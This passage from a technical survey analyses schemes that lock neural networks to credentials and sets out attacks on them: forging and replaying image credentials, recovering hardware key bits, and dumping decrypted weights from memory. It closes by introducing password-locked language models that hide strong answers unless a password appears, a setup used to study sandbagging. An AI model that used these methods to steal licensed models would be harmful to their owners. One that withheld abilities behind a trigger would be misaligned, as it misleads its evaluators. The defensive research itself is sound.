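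For this search, the attacker needs the weights, or must work from something else, such as intercepted inputs, and needs a way to recognise good predictions, usually labelled data. The stolen weights must also already contain most of the model's ability, as they do when the credential makes up less than a thousandth of the model's numbers. Much the same applies to AoD-IP's credential token. An owner could make the search harder by withholding more of the model, but the credential would then be much larger.

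An exact comparison rules out substitute passports. Xu and colleagues also describe a version of CHIP for hosted models. The customer sends a passport and a certificate, and the server hashes the pair and compares the result with the stored signature before running the model. This check accepted all 100 genuine pairs and rejected all 300 forgeries. But it is a separate program that runs before the model, so a thief who has the model's files can leave it out.

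## Credentials hidden in each input: interception, forging and replay

Some models require the credential inside every input, unlike a passport, which stays with the model. The user's software alters each picture slightly before submitting it, and the model answers properly only if the alteration is there. An eavesdropper can therefore record a request and try to transfer its credential to a new picture.

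### A pattern in the corner of the picture

The simplest credential of this kind is a small pattern of bright pixels. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, stamp one on the bottom right corner of about half the training pictures. They keep the correct labels for those and give the rest wrong labels. The resulting network, M-LOCK, classifies stamped pictures well and unstamped ones badly. They decided against using two networks, one good and one bad, with a detector to choose between them, because a thief could keep the good one.

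They tried three kinds of wrong label. The table gives the percent accuracy for one of their two patterns. Without a lock, the networks scored 89.8% on CIFAR10 and 98.2% on German traffic signs.

| Label for unstamped training pictures | CIFAR10, stamped | CIFAR10, unstamped | Traffic signs, stamped | Traffic signs, unstamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed category | 89.5 | 10.2 | 86.3 | 6.3 |
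| The next category in order | 89.9 | 1.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| A random category | 90.4 | 8.1 | 96.3 | 49.4 |

Moving every label to the next category gives the lowest unauthorized accuracy but hardly any protection. The network has presumably learned the shifted labels about as well as the correct ones, so anyone who shifts its answers back one category should be right about 90% of the time on CIFAR10. Xu, Cui and colleagues (*IDEA*, 2024) raise this objection to a later gate that uses the same rule, because a few labelled pictures can reveal the rule.

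Random labels worked badly on traffic signs, where the locked network still recognised almost half of the unstamped pictures. (Ren and colleagues write that all three versions misclassified more than 90% of unstamped signs, but their table contradicts this.) A likely reason is that random labels don't train the network towards any particular wrong answer, so what it learned from the stamped pictures can still lead it to the right one.

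An eavesdropper needs only one recorded picture to forge M-LOCK's credential. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is plainly visible, and copying the corner that contains it onto another picture should unlock the model. The authorized patch in non-transferable learning is also a fixed pattern, but a thief would need the right kind of data as well as the patch.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the pattern could come from the hardware, for example from custom scratches on a camera lens. *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly derives the pattern from a chip's fingerprint, a response that depends on tiny manufacturing variations in that chip. The method also excludes the correct category when drawing random labels. A ResNet-18 trained this way was 94.13% accurate on CIFAR10 with the pattern and 6.02% without it.

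The chip may be impossible to clone, but the pattern it produces is ordinary image data. If the pattern is the same for every picture, someone who records it can presumably use it on any machine.

Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who has the model's weights and labelled pictures but no recording. The attacker searches for a pattern and for a mask m that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

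image′ = (1 − m) × image + m × pattern

The search lowers the model's error on the altered pictures and penalizes large masks. It broke the initial design. The revised design uses randomized smoothing, which trains the model on noisy pictures and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input. With smoothing, the forged pattern gave 9.25% accuracy, compared with 9.47% for pictures without any pattern.

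Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee. No change to the picture smaller than a radius R can alter the vote, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the amount of noise, p is a lower bound on the winning category's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. R is a straight-line distance between two pictures, treated as lists of pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing each colour value in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels by 0.5 moves the picture by about 2.6, far outside that radius.

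The guarantee can't rule out forgery in general. The genuine pattern turns wrong answers into right ones, so on the pictures where it does this, it must be a larger change than R. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a forged pattern of the same size either. Someone with the files could also skip the vote and use the underlying network directly.

### AuthNet's mask

AuthNet spreads its credential over the whole picture, because its mask and offset change every pixel (image′ = mask × image + offset).

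Cai and colleagues tested an attack by an eavesdropper who has recorded pictures before and after the change. The attacker subtracts each original from its altered version, averages the differences, and adds the average to new pictures. With 100 to 500 pairs, this raised the attacker's accuracy from 23.0% to about 40% on one network and from 34.8% to about 48% on another. Adding random noise to the authorized pictures reduced it to about 29% on the first network and 40% on the second.

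More pairs didn't help this attacker because the mask multiplies the pixel. The difference between the two versions therefore depends on how bright the pixel was, so no single average difference can be right for every picture.

A better attack needs only school algebra. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in one original and 0.7 in another, and the altered versions have 0.18 and 0.38. Then

mask = (0.38 − 0.18) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.4

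offset = 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Two pairs are therefore enough to recover the credential at every pixel whose value differs between the two originals. Rounding and the added noise would introduce errors, but an attacker could reduce them by fitting a straight line through more pairs. Cai and colleagues don't report this attack, so their figures probably understate what an eavesdropper can do.

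Another test gave the attacker the weights and labelled pictures but no recordings. The attacker searches step by step for a mask and offset, much as the 2023 attack on passports did. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Share of training data | Forged mask | Genuine mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 10% | 70.9 | 87.0 |
| ResNet18 | 5% | 71.1 | 90.6 |
| ResNet50 | 2% | 66.5 | 74.5 |

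Cai and colleagues argue that an attacker would need at least half the training data to come within ten points of the original model. The last row appears to conflict with this, since the mask forged with 2% of the data came within eight points of the genuine one. Each search ran for only ten passes over the data, so a longer one might have done better.

### IDEA's image-specific changes

In IDEA, a key changes each picture differently, so a change copied from one picture won't work on another. Each customer gets a key of 256 bits, or 1,024 for larger pictures, and a copy of the model that should work only with that key. Half the bits identify the owner and half the customer. The customer's software hides the key invisibly in each picture using an encoder, a small network that is the same for all customers. The owner keeps the matching decoder, which can read the key from a picture.

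Xu and colleagues, who later designed CHIP, build a customer's model by first training three networks. One, the working network, classifies pictures that contain the right key. They train the other two, which handle pictures with no key and pictures with a wrong key, so that their internal values reveal as little as possible about those of the working network. A thief could easily pick the working network out of the three, so they then train a single network to imitate all three, including their behaviour in four of the inner layers.

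On CIFAR10, a ResNet-18 built this way was 93.2% accurate with the right key, 10.1% with no key and 9.7% with a wrong one. The unprotected model scored 93.6%. Among models built for ten customers, no customer's key gave more than 20% accuracy on another customer's model.

On small pictures, IDEA is nearly all-or-nothing, like a password, as three wrong bits reduced accuracy to 21% or less. Accuracy fell more gradually on the larger pictures in ImageNet-10, where one wrong bit lowered it by about 4 points and it took 13 to lower it by more than 40. An attacker with a nearly correct key could use that gradual change to correct it, but one starting from a random key, which has about 512 wrong bits, would learn little from it.

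Xu and colleagues gave an eavesdropper the stolen model and between 500 and 5,000 pairs of original and encoded pictures. The eavesdropper used the pairs to train a network to imitate the encoder running with that customer's key. The table gives the stolen model's accuracy, in percent, on pictures altered by this network.

| Intercepted pairs | CIFAR10 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs | ImageNet-10 |
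|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 12.7 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| 2,000 | 13.4 | 22.7 | 30.1 | 15.6 |
| 3,000 | 16.1 | 29.8 | 34.7 | 16.2 |
| 5,000 | 56.8 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 27.9 |

They conclude that IDEA resists even this attack, because 5,000 pairs are hard to collect and 56.8% is still far below normal accuracy. But accuracy was still rising at 5,000 pairs, steeply on CIFAR10. At a hospital that classifies 10,000 scans a month, someone who could read both the scan archive and the classifier's traffic could collect 5,000 pairs in about two weeks.

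A dishonest customer might be able to steal another customer's key without any pairs. Every encoded picture contains the whole key, and the owner's decoder reads it correctly from a single picture about 99% of the time. A customer has the encoder, so they could hide random keys in their own pictures and train a decoder to read them back. That decoder might also work on another customer's intercepted picture. The interception tests don't cover this attack because they assume the attacker doesn't have the encoder.

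Xu and colleagues also let customers prove that they hold a licence, without revealing the key, by sending the owner an encoded picture. As described, the customer chooses the picture, so an eavesdropper could record an encoded picture and resend it to pass as the customer. The owner could prevent this by choosing a new picture each time and asking the customer to encode it.

### How LymphNode checks 32 bits

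LymphNode checks for an exact match instead of training a network to recognise the credential. The owner adds noise to some channels of a finished model without changing its weights. The owner's program chooses the channels by measuring how strongly the model's error reacts to small changes in each channel's weights. It then adjusts the noise step by step to make the error as large as possible, within a limit on the size of each value.

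The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR10 with noise in 60% of a layer's channels. The random noise is of comparable size and affects the same channels.

| Network | With the credential | Random noise | Optimized noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.5 | 85.4 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.8 | 74.2 | 25.6 |
| ViT-Tiny | 91.8 | 39.8 | 11.8 |
| ViT-Small | 89.4 | 27.0 | 10.0 |
| DenseNet | 95.8 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
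| AlexNet | 90.5 | 12.7 | 9.8 |

Optimizing the noise clearly matters for the ResNets, because random noise has little effect on them. The optimization needs only 50 to 100 pictures, so an owner who no longer has the training data can still lock a model. The pictures can come from another dataset, though the lock may then be weaker. Noise that Pei and colleagues optimized on CIFAR10 left a gap of 46 points between authorized and unauthorized accuracy on an STL10 model, compared with 83 points on CIFAR10 itself.

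The credential is in the output of the first convolution layer, where each value is a weighted sum of a small patch of pixels. The program reads one bit from each of 32 secretly chosen values. For a value y, the bit is

b = ⌊|y| × 2⁶⌋ mod 2,

which means multiplying the size of y by 64, rounding down, and taking 0 if the result is even and 1 if it is odd. If y is 0.40, the product is 25.6, which rounds down to 25, so the bit is 1. If y rises to 0.41, the product is 26.24 and the bit becomes 0. A tiny change to the pixels can therefore flip a bit. The program cancels the noise only if all 32 bits match the key.

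An authorized user's software has to alter each picture by random search, one patch at a time, until the bits match. Suppose the 32 bits come from eight patches with four bits each. A random change to a patch gives the right four bits about once in 16 tries, so the whole picture takes about 8 × 16 = 128 tries. Pei and colleagues prepared 1,000 pictures in less than two seconds.

An outsider who doesn't know the key has to guess all 32 bits at once rather than patch by patch, because the model's output shows only whether they are all correct. This gives the legitimate user a large advantage.

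On a laptop graphics card, the check increased a ResNet-18's time per picture from 1.70 to 2.74 milliseconds. In batches of 128, it reduced the speed from 6,893 to 5,875 pictures a second.

JPEG compression can destroy the credential, though. At quality 80, only 15.6% of prepared pictures still opened the gate if the software had refined them in 10 rounds, compared with 99.8% after 50 rounds. At quality 60, 14.4% failed to open it even after 50 rounds. If a hospital compressed its licensed scans before sending them, it could get wrong diagnoses with no alert.

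### Forging with 500 intercepted pairs

Pei and colleagues gave an attacker 500 pairs of unauthorized and authorized pictures and two ways to imitate the credential. One averages the differences between the paired pictures, as in the attack on AuthNet. The other trains a U-Net, a network that redraws pictures, to turn unauthorized pictures into authorized ones. For comparison, they also attacked two simpler gates, one that uses a visible 3-by-3-pixel patch as the credential and one that uses a faint pattern blended over the whole picture. The table gives the percentage of forgeries that succeeded.

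| Credential | Averaged difference | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended pattern | 0.0 | 23.8 |
| LymphNode | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The visible patch fell to both attacks, which bears out the worry about M-LOCK. The blended pattern probably did better than it deserved. Blending at 10% strength follows the rule

image′ = 0.9 × image + 0.1 × pattern,

so an attacker who knows the strength can recover the pattern from one pair, apart from rounding errors. Averaging the differences fails because the original picture doesn't cancel out.

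LymphNode's result is better evidence, because its credential changes from picture to picture. Pei and colleagues explain that a U-Net produces smooth approximations, and that errors too small to see are enough to flip the bits. The check also hides partial success, because it requires every bit to match. A forger who got each bit right 75% of the time would match all 32 only about once in 10,000 attempts.

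Security also depends on the number of pairs. With 500 pairs, IDEA looked just as secure as LymphNode, and forged pictures did no better than guessing on CIFAR10. IDEA looked much less secure with 5,000. LymphNode's check may hold up better than IDEA's with more pairs because it doesn't accept near misses, but Pei and colleagues tested only 500.

Copying patches exactly from an accepted picture ought to work too, though neither of their attacks does this. Each value in the first layer depends only on the pixels in its own patch, so pasting the relevant patches into the same places in a new picture preserves those values and all 32 bits. In the example with eight patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the forger would replace 72 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR10 picture, and a much smaller share of a medical scan.

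To find the patches, the forger could change an accepted picture one small block at a time, resubmitting it after each change. If the model's prediction then fails, the block probably contains part of the credential. This would take perhaps a few hundred queries and no access to the weights. Pei and colleagues don't report such a test, so this is an inference from their description. It suggests that a single intercepted picture could be more useful to the forger than the 500 pairs.

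### Guessing an accepted picture

An attacker with no recordings can submit random variations of a picture until one passes. At 5,875 tries a second, the average of 2³² tries would take about 8.5 days, and the attacker would have an even chance of success after about 5.9 days. Ten machines running the same protected model would reduce the average to about 20 hours. These times are estimates based on the reported speed, and Pei and colleagues did not attempt this attack. The estimates assume that the attacker can run the model at full speed for days without anyone noticing.

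To recognise success, the attacker could start with a labelled picture that the locked model gets wrong and wait for a confident correct answer.

The search finds one accepted picture rather than the key, but that is enough for the attacker if copying patches works. Lengthening the key to 64 bits would raise the average guessing time to about 100 million years, while the owner's software would need only about twice as many tries to prepare a picture. The longer key wouldn't prevent anyone from copying patches out of a recorded picture.

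### Fine-tuning and the trusted machine

Pei and colleagues also tried to remove the lock by fine-tuning. The attacker had the model's weights and 10% of the clean CIFAR10 training data, but didn't know how the added check worked. After 50 passes over the data, accuracy without the credential recovered to 52.46%, compared with about 95% for the original model. A model with passport layers recovered to 54.89% under the same attack.

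Pei and colleagues take this as a sign that LymphNode is as robust as passports, but the 2023 attack on passports reached 92% on a ResNet-18 with the same share of the data. A thief with LymphNode's files wouldn't need to train anything. The original weights are unchanged, so deleting the step that adds the noise should restore full accuracy.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that only a trusted runtime environment, which they assume, prevents this. That environment must also keep the 32-bit key secret, because the program needs the key for its check.

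### Replaying a recorded picture

Replay requires none of this work. The check that Pei and colleagues describe depends only on the 32 bits in the picture. It has no expiry date, counter or fresh value from the verifier, so a picture that passed once should pass again. They didn't test this, but it follows from the rule. M-LOCK, AuthNet and IDEA should accept recorded pictures for the same reason.

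A perfect score against forged pictures therefore doesn't show that the gate can stop recorded ones, which are genuine. The gate could store the pictures it has accepted and reject exact repeats, but an eavesdropper could evade this by changing one pixel outside the patches that LymphNode checks.

Thousands of recorded scans could also help someone copy the model. In the copying test by Pei and colleagues, LymphNode's lock kept copies below 16% accuracy. Two earlier defences, which distort a model's answers to make them less useful for training, limited copies to 45% to 49% after 50,000 queries, and their accuracy was still rising. AuthNet also limited copying, with copies of its locked VGG13 reaching about 26%, compared with 83% to 86% for copies of the unprotected network.

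The attackers in these tests had no credential, but recorded pictures contain one. Without any defence, attackers built a copy with 56.25% accuracy from 5,000 queries and one with 66.16% from 10,000. An eavesdropper with that many varied recordings might do about as well against LymphNode. If the recordings include the model's replies, the eavesdropper already has the data needed to train a copy and doesn't need to query the model.

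### Signing the picture

A digital signature could stop an eavesdropper from moving a credential to another picture. The user has a private key that turns a message into a signature, and the gate has a public key that can check signatures but can't make them. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) runs such a check next to an image classifier. The message and its signature can be hidden in the lowest bits of the picture's pixels. Someone who extracts the public key from the device can't use it to prepare their own pictures, as they could with LymphNode's key.

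Ngo and colleagues prove that someone who has seen any number of validly signed inputs can't feasibly produce a new one. Their definition of success excludes inputs the attacker has already seen, so the theorem covers forging but not replay.

Even the protection against forging depends on what the message contains. In one design, the message consists of a chosen text and the picture's category. An eavesdropper could apparently copy the message and its signature into another picture, and the signature would still be valid. In another design, each user receives one signature on a message of their choice, so the signature is a static credential.

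For the hospital, the signature would have to cover the whole scan, apart from the bits that store the signature itself. The contractor with the network tap could then resend an old scan but couldn't attach the old scan's signature to a new one. Resending the old scan would fail too if the signed message included a fresh value from the verifier, as it does in protocols against replay.

Ngo and colleagues claim protection only against attackers who can query the model but can't see inside it. A thief who has the files can leave out the signature check, as with CHIP's hash check.

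## Keys that unlock the weights: Deep-Lock, hardware keys and AdaLoc

Deleting a signature check doesn't help a thief if the weights in the stolen file don't work. Several designs therefore store only unusable weights and require a key to restore them. The program on the hospital's computer would need that key before it could classify a scan.

### Encrypting every weight

Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypt every weight of a finished model. The owner picks one master key. A key schedule, which is an algorithm that stretches a short key into a long series of keys, derives a separate key k for each weight. The program locks and unlocks the weights with

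locked weight = S[weight ⊕ k]

weight = S⁻¹[locked weight] ⊕ k.

The operation ⊕ compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. S is a fixed, public substitution table that reorders the numbers from 0 to 255, and S⁻¹ reverses the substitution. Alam and colleagues take the table and the key schedule from AES, a widely used encryption standard.

Computers commonly store a weight of 0.15625 as the four bytes 62, 32, 0 and 0. Suppose the key for this weight is 90, 19, 196 and 127.

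| Step | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 | Read as a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 62 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0.15625 |
| Weight ⊕ key | 100 | 51 | 196 | 127 | |
| After the substitution table | 67 | 195 | 28 | 210 | about 390.2 |

The stored file contains 390.2, which would swamp the other numbers in its layer. With the right key, the program reads the table backwards to get 100 from 67, then computes 100 ⊕ 90 to recover 62. If the first key byte were 91, the program would get 63, and the weight would be 0.625, four times too large.

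The user supplies the master key with every query. Alam and colleagues tested three small image classifiers with the correct key and with 100 random incorrect keys. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Data | Number of weights | Right key | Wrong keys, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 86,166 | 99.22 | 9.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 180,438 | 90.99 | 10.47 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,250,858 | 77.78 | 9.97 |

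The right key restores the original accuracy exactly, because decryption returns the same weights. Decryption adds time to each prediction, and the work grows with the size of the model because the program has to decrypt every weight. Alam and colleagues call the added time insignificant for the two smaller models but comparatively high for the CIFAR10 model, and they expect dedicated hardware to reduce it.

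The attacker has the model's structure, all its encrypted weights and some labelled data, but not the key. Fine-tuning the locked models on 10% of the training data left accuracy at the level of guessing, which shows that the encrypted weights are useless as a starting point. However, an attacker with that much data could discard the weights and train a new model, probably with much better results.

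### A weakness in Deep-Lock's cipher

Deep-Lock borrows parts of AES but leaves out most of what makes AES strong. The full cipher repeats its steps at least ten times and mixes the bytes with one another. Deep-Lock applies one ⊕ and one table lookup, so anyone who knows a weight's original value can compute its key:

k = S⁻¹[locked weight] ⊕ weight.

In the example, 67 maps back to 100, and 100 ⊕ 62 gives the key byte 90. The AES key schedule can also be run backwards, so 16 consecutive bytes of its output are enough to reconstruct a 128-bit master key. If Deep-Lock's schedule has the same property, knowing the values of four neighbouring weights would be enough to unlock the whole model.

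Owners often build on a public model and leave some of its layers unchanged, so an attacker could look up those layers' original weights. Alam and colleagues don't consider an attacker who knows any original weights. A vendor could avoid this problem by encrypting the file with complete AES in a standard mode.

### Keys held in the chip

A user who types in a master key can also give it away. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, put the key in a chip instead. In their design, HPNN, the owner can publish the weights, but the model works properly only on a device that contains the key. Without the key, accuracy fell by 73 to 80 points.

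HPNN doesn't encrypt the weights. It selects some of the network's neurons and gives each one a key bit K, which is 0 or 1. The chip computes

value = (−1)^K × (weights × inputs + bias),

so a key bit of 1 reverses the sign. With the wrong sign, a neuron that should pass on 2.0 passes on nothing, because the next step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. The owner fixes the key before training, and the weights adjust to it.

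Someone who learns the key no longer needs the chip. Reversing a neuron's sign has the same effect as reversing the signs of its weights and bias, so a thief could use the key to make those changes once and then run the model on ordinary hardware.

### Recovering the key from a working device

In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered complete HPNN keys in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. Their attacker has the published weights and a licensed device that returns scores for its answers, but has no training data and cannot read the chip. The hospital would have this level of access as soon as it received its device.

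The attack relies on an input at which a neuron's value is exactly zero. Reversing the sign of zero has no effect, so the neuron's own key bit doesn't change where this point is. To find it, the attacker picks a random line through the input space, tracks the neuron's value along the line in a copy of the network, and locates where the value crosses zero. The attacker then calculates a tiny change to the input that affects this neuron and no other neuron in its layer.

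Suppose the change raises the neuron's value in the copy from 0 to 0.01. If the key bit is 0, the device also computes 0.01, ReLU passes it on, and the device's output changes slightly. If the key bit is 1, the device computes −0.01, ReLU turns it into 0, and the output stays the same. A change in the opposite direction then affects the output, which confirms the bit. The attacker works through the network one layer at a time, because the zero points in each layer depend on the key bits in earlier layers.

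Sometimes no input change affects only one neuron, for example when a layer is wider than one before it. Li and colleagues then replace the unknown signs with adjustable numbers between −1 and 1. They adjust the numbers by gradient descent until the copy's outputs match the device's on random inputs, then round each number to a sign. Zero points in the next layer show whether the result is right. If it isn't, the program flips the least certain bits first and checks again.

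The full attack recovered every key bit in all twelve tests. The next table shows the longest key tested on each network. Its "gradient only" column gives the share of bits recovered by fitting all the signs at once.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key (%) | Accuracy, wrong keys (%) | Bits recovered, gradient only (%) | Queries, full attack | Time, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
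| Small two-layer network | 128 | 98.1 | 7.5 | 87.6 | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0 | 16.4 | 85.9 | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18 | 196 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 56.6 | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 54.6 | 95,808 | 1.9 hours |

On the small network, the attack needed exactly three more queries for each additional key bit, so a longer key gave almost no extra protection against it, even though guessing a 128-bit key would take about 10³⁸ tries.

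The gradient alone did little better than random guessing on the two larger networks. But a thief wouldn't have needed an attack there, because random wrong keys lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Li and colleagues had spread at most 196 key bits over networks with far more neurons, which probably explains why accuracy fell so much less than Chakraborty and colleagues report. Locking more neurons should lower accuracy further for unauthorized users, but it would also give the attacker more bits to recover.

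Li and colleagues argue that their attack extends to other locks that attach key bits to a ReLU network. They suggest building the bits into the chip's arithmetic circuits, where each would affect many calculations at once, but leave this to future research. Chakraborty and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. A device that returned only the top category would at least make the attack harder, because the attacker has to see tiny changes in the scores.

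### Recovering the key from the stolen weights

In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked a lock without using the device. Rajendran and colleagues designed the lock for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. A chip's manufacturing variations supply a 256-bit key, and each bit determines whether two neighbouring columns of weights swap places. Without the key, a digit classifier's accuracy drops from 96% to 53%.

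Basak and colleagues assume that the attacker has read the swapped weights out of the chip's memory, for example with tiny probes, and has 5,000 labelled digits. The attacker starts with a key of all zeros and tries both values of each bit in turn, keeping the value that gives better accuracy. This takes 512 measurements, while trying every possible key would take up to 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

After about seven minutes on ordinary processors, this search had recovered 85% of the bits on average, and the model was 93.5% accurate. Trying eight bits at a time took an hour and raised accuracy only to 93.9%. A new network trained on the same 5,000 digits reached 59% accuracy, so most of the attacker's success came from the stolen weights.

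The test was easier than a real attack in one respect. Basak and colleagues used the same key for all three locked layers, while the security estimate for the original design assumes a separate key for each. With separate keys, wrong swaps in the other layers would make each correct guess harder to notice.

The search works because every correct swap repairs a little of the network. Deep-Lock gives an attacker much less of this feedback. Correcting one weight out of a million leaves the rest unusable, and accuracy stays at the level of guessing. *WeightLock* (2023) also aims to limit this feedback, using memory cells that each depend on a key. In simulations on CIFAR10, accuracy was only 10% even when 80% of the keys had leaked, although this doesn't show how hard it would be to search for the rest.

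### AdaLoc

If the vendor retrains the hospital's classifier on newer scans after delivery, this can undo the lock, just as it can undo the restrictions in non-transferable learning. AdaLoc, the design in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, prevents this by using some of the model's own weights as the key and updating only those weights in all later training.

To choose the key, the program adds up the absolute values of the weights in each filter, the small grid of weights that computes one channel. A filter with weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3 scores 1.2, while one with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.05 scores 0.25. The weights in the top-scoring 5% of filters in each layer become the key. The owner records their positions and values, then sets those weights to zero in the delivered file. An authorized program writes the values back. For an update, the owner trains only these weights and sends the authorized user their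 new values, while the rest of the file stays the same.

The AdaLoc paper compares training only the key with retraining all the weights. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-152 reached 88.9% when only the key was trained and 87.4% when everything was. Training a random 5% of the network gave 28.6%, and training the 5% with the smallest weights gave 10.3%, so the result depends heavily on which weights are trained. The method did worse on some text, scoring 1.6 to 8.3 points below full retraining when classifying the sentiment of tweets.

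They also locked a ResNet-152 trained on images of digits and adapted it to other images. The table shows percent accuracy after adaptation for AdaLoc and three earlier designs that also withhold or distort selected weights.

| Design | CIFAR10, with key | CIFAR10, without key | CIFAR-100, with key | CIFAR-100, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 94.3 | 91.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| NNSplitter | 94.3 | 93.4 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
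| CoreLocker | 94.3 | 80.1 | 87.4 | 76.3 |
| AdaLoc | 91.3 | 10.0 | 88.9 | 1.0 |

AdaLoc lets owners update a locked model without delivering a whole new file each time, which the owners of the other models would have had to do to lock them again after training. Because AdaLoc's file stays fixed, however, a leaked old key still opens the old version of the model, no matter how many updates follow.

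### Filling in AdaLoc's missing weights

The designers also present a proof that removing the key limits how much the model's outputs vary. For L layers and a withheld share α, the limit is multiplied by (1 − α)^L, which is 0.36 for 20 layers with 5% withheld. But multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest, so the evidence that the lock works comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

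In the forgery test, an attacker fine-tuned the locked model with 20% of the training data. Accuracy rose to at most 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST, 26.6% on CIFAR10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. These figures are suspiciously low, because a small network trained from scratch on 20% of Fashion-MNIST (12,000 labelled pictures of clothing) should do far better than 28%. The attack may have failed because of its settings.

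A better attack would freeze the other weights and train only the missing ones, which is how the owner adapts the model. The attacker knows exactly where the missing weights belong because they are zeros in the locked file, as AdaLoc's designers acknowledge. The image models in the tests began as public networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so the attacker might also have good starting values. Copying the missing 5% of weights from the public network might restore much of the model before any training.

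Nobody has reported such a test, and the designers' analysis excludes attackers who exploit the selection rule. They tested only fine-tuning and rely on earlier work on CoreLocker for other methods, such as adding small trainable modules. They also cite an estimate that a supercomputer would need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network, but the successful attacks on passports and HPNN didn't depend on exhaustive guessing.

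### Decrypted weights in memory

Complete AES would resist all the searches described so far. At a billion guesses a second, finding a 128-bit key would take about 5 × 10²¹ years on average. If the clinic across town stole only the encrypted file, it would learn almost nothing except the file's size.

However, the hospital's computer can't multiply a scan by encrypted weights, so the program has to hold the real ones at some point during each prediction. Alam and colleagues argue that Deep-Lock never leaves the unlocked model in memory, because it decrypts the weights anew for every query. That shortens the time the weights are exposed, but a technician who controls the computer could have the program save each weight as it is decrypted. For the largest of their three models, the saved weights would fill a 5-megabyte file. The technician could also copy the master key, which has to be in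 memory too.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for most large networks. Hiding a cipher inside a neural network isn't a safe alternative. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies networks that compute AES correctly when every input is 0 or 1. An attacker can feed such a network values between 0 and 1, which ordinary AES doesn't accept, and use the outputs to recover parts of the key. Kim and Lee also attack a protected version by exploiting the way computers round numbers.

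### What trusted hardware adds

Trusted hardware holds the weights where the computer's owner can't easily read them. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor whose memory no other program, not even the operating system, can access. The vendor could encrypt the model so that only the hospital's chip can decrypt it, and the technician would never see the key.

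Memory outside the chip also needs protection. *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* notes that an attacker can steal weights by monitoring the connection between a phone's neural processor and its memory. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) designed GuardNN, an accelerator that encrypts the data it stores off the chip, so the owner has to trust only the chip. Encryption takes time and circuitry, and Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) describe the overhead of existing protections as excessive. They try to reduce it by adapting the size of the encrypted blocks to the pattern of memory traffic.

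Memory is another limit. According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, programs in the protected part of the kind of processor used in phones typically have about 10 megabytes of secure memory. A ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, and 5% of them take up 12 megabytes at the usual precision or 6 megabytes at half precision. For a language model with 7 billion weights, 5% would take up 700 megabytes even at half precision. Larger systems can protect whole models. For example, Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini inside protected hardware in Google's data centres.

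AdaLoc saves space by keeping only the key weights in the enclave and the rest in ordinary memory. This split could expose the key unless the designer disguises the values that pass between the enclave and ordinary memory. Each output of a filter is a sum of known inputs multiplied by secret weights, so it gives the attacker one equation. A 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, and in a layer of 32 by 32 positions it produces 1,024 outputs per picture. One or two pictures might be enough to solve for all the weights, without labels or a search.

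Attackers can also target the chip itself. Basak and colleagues list microprobes, lasers and X-ray methods for reading stored weights. Power use and electromagnetic signals can also reveal secrets, and the order in which a chip reads memory can expose a network's structure even when the contents are encrypted. These attacks require skill and equipment, so for most vendors they are a smaller worry than a technician copying the model onto a memory stick. AdaLoc's threat model excludes these attacks.

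Even a perfect chip checks only that the model is running on the right machine. No key crosses the network, so an eavesdropper can't record one, but anyone who can reach the device can use the model. The radiologist could run a friend's scans, and the contractor with the network tap could submit new scans if the hospital's software didn't check who sent them.

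## Passwords and keys for language models

A language model takes text as input, so its credential can be a phrase that the user types. Suppose the hospital also licenses a language model to help its doctors write reports. The vendor could train the model to give its best answers only when the prompt, the text that a doctor submits, contains a password. Zeng and Lu used a secret sentence in this way for a classifier with three possible answers. A password can also lock a whole ability, such as writing code.

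### Training a password into the model

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and writes by predicting one token after another. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned such models on two sets of examples:

prompt → answer from a weak model

password + prompt + password → answer from a strong model

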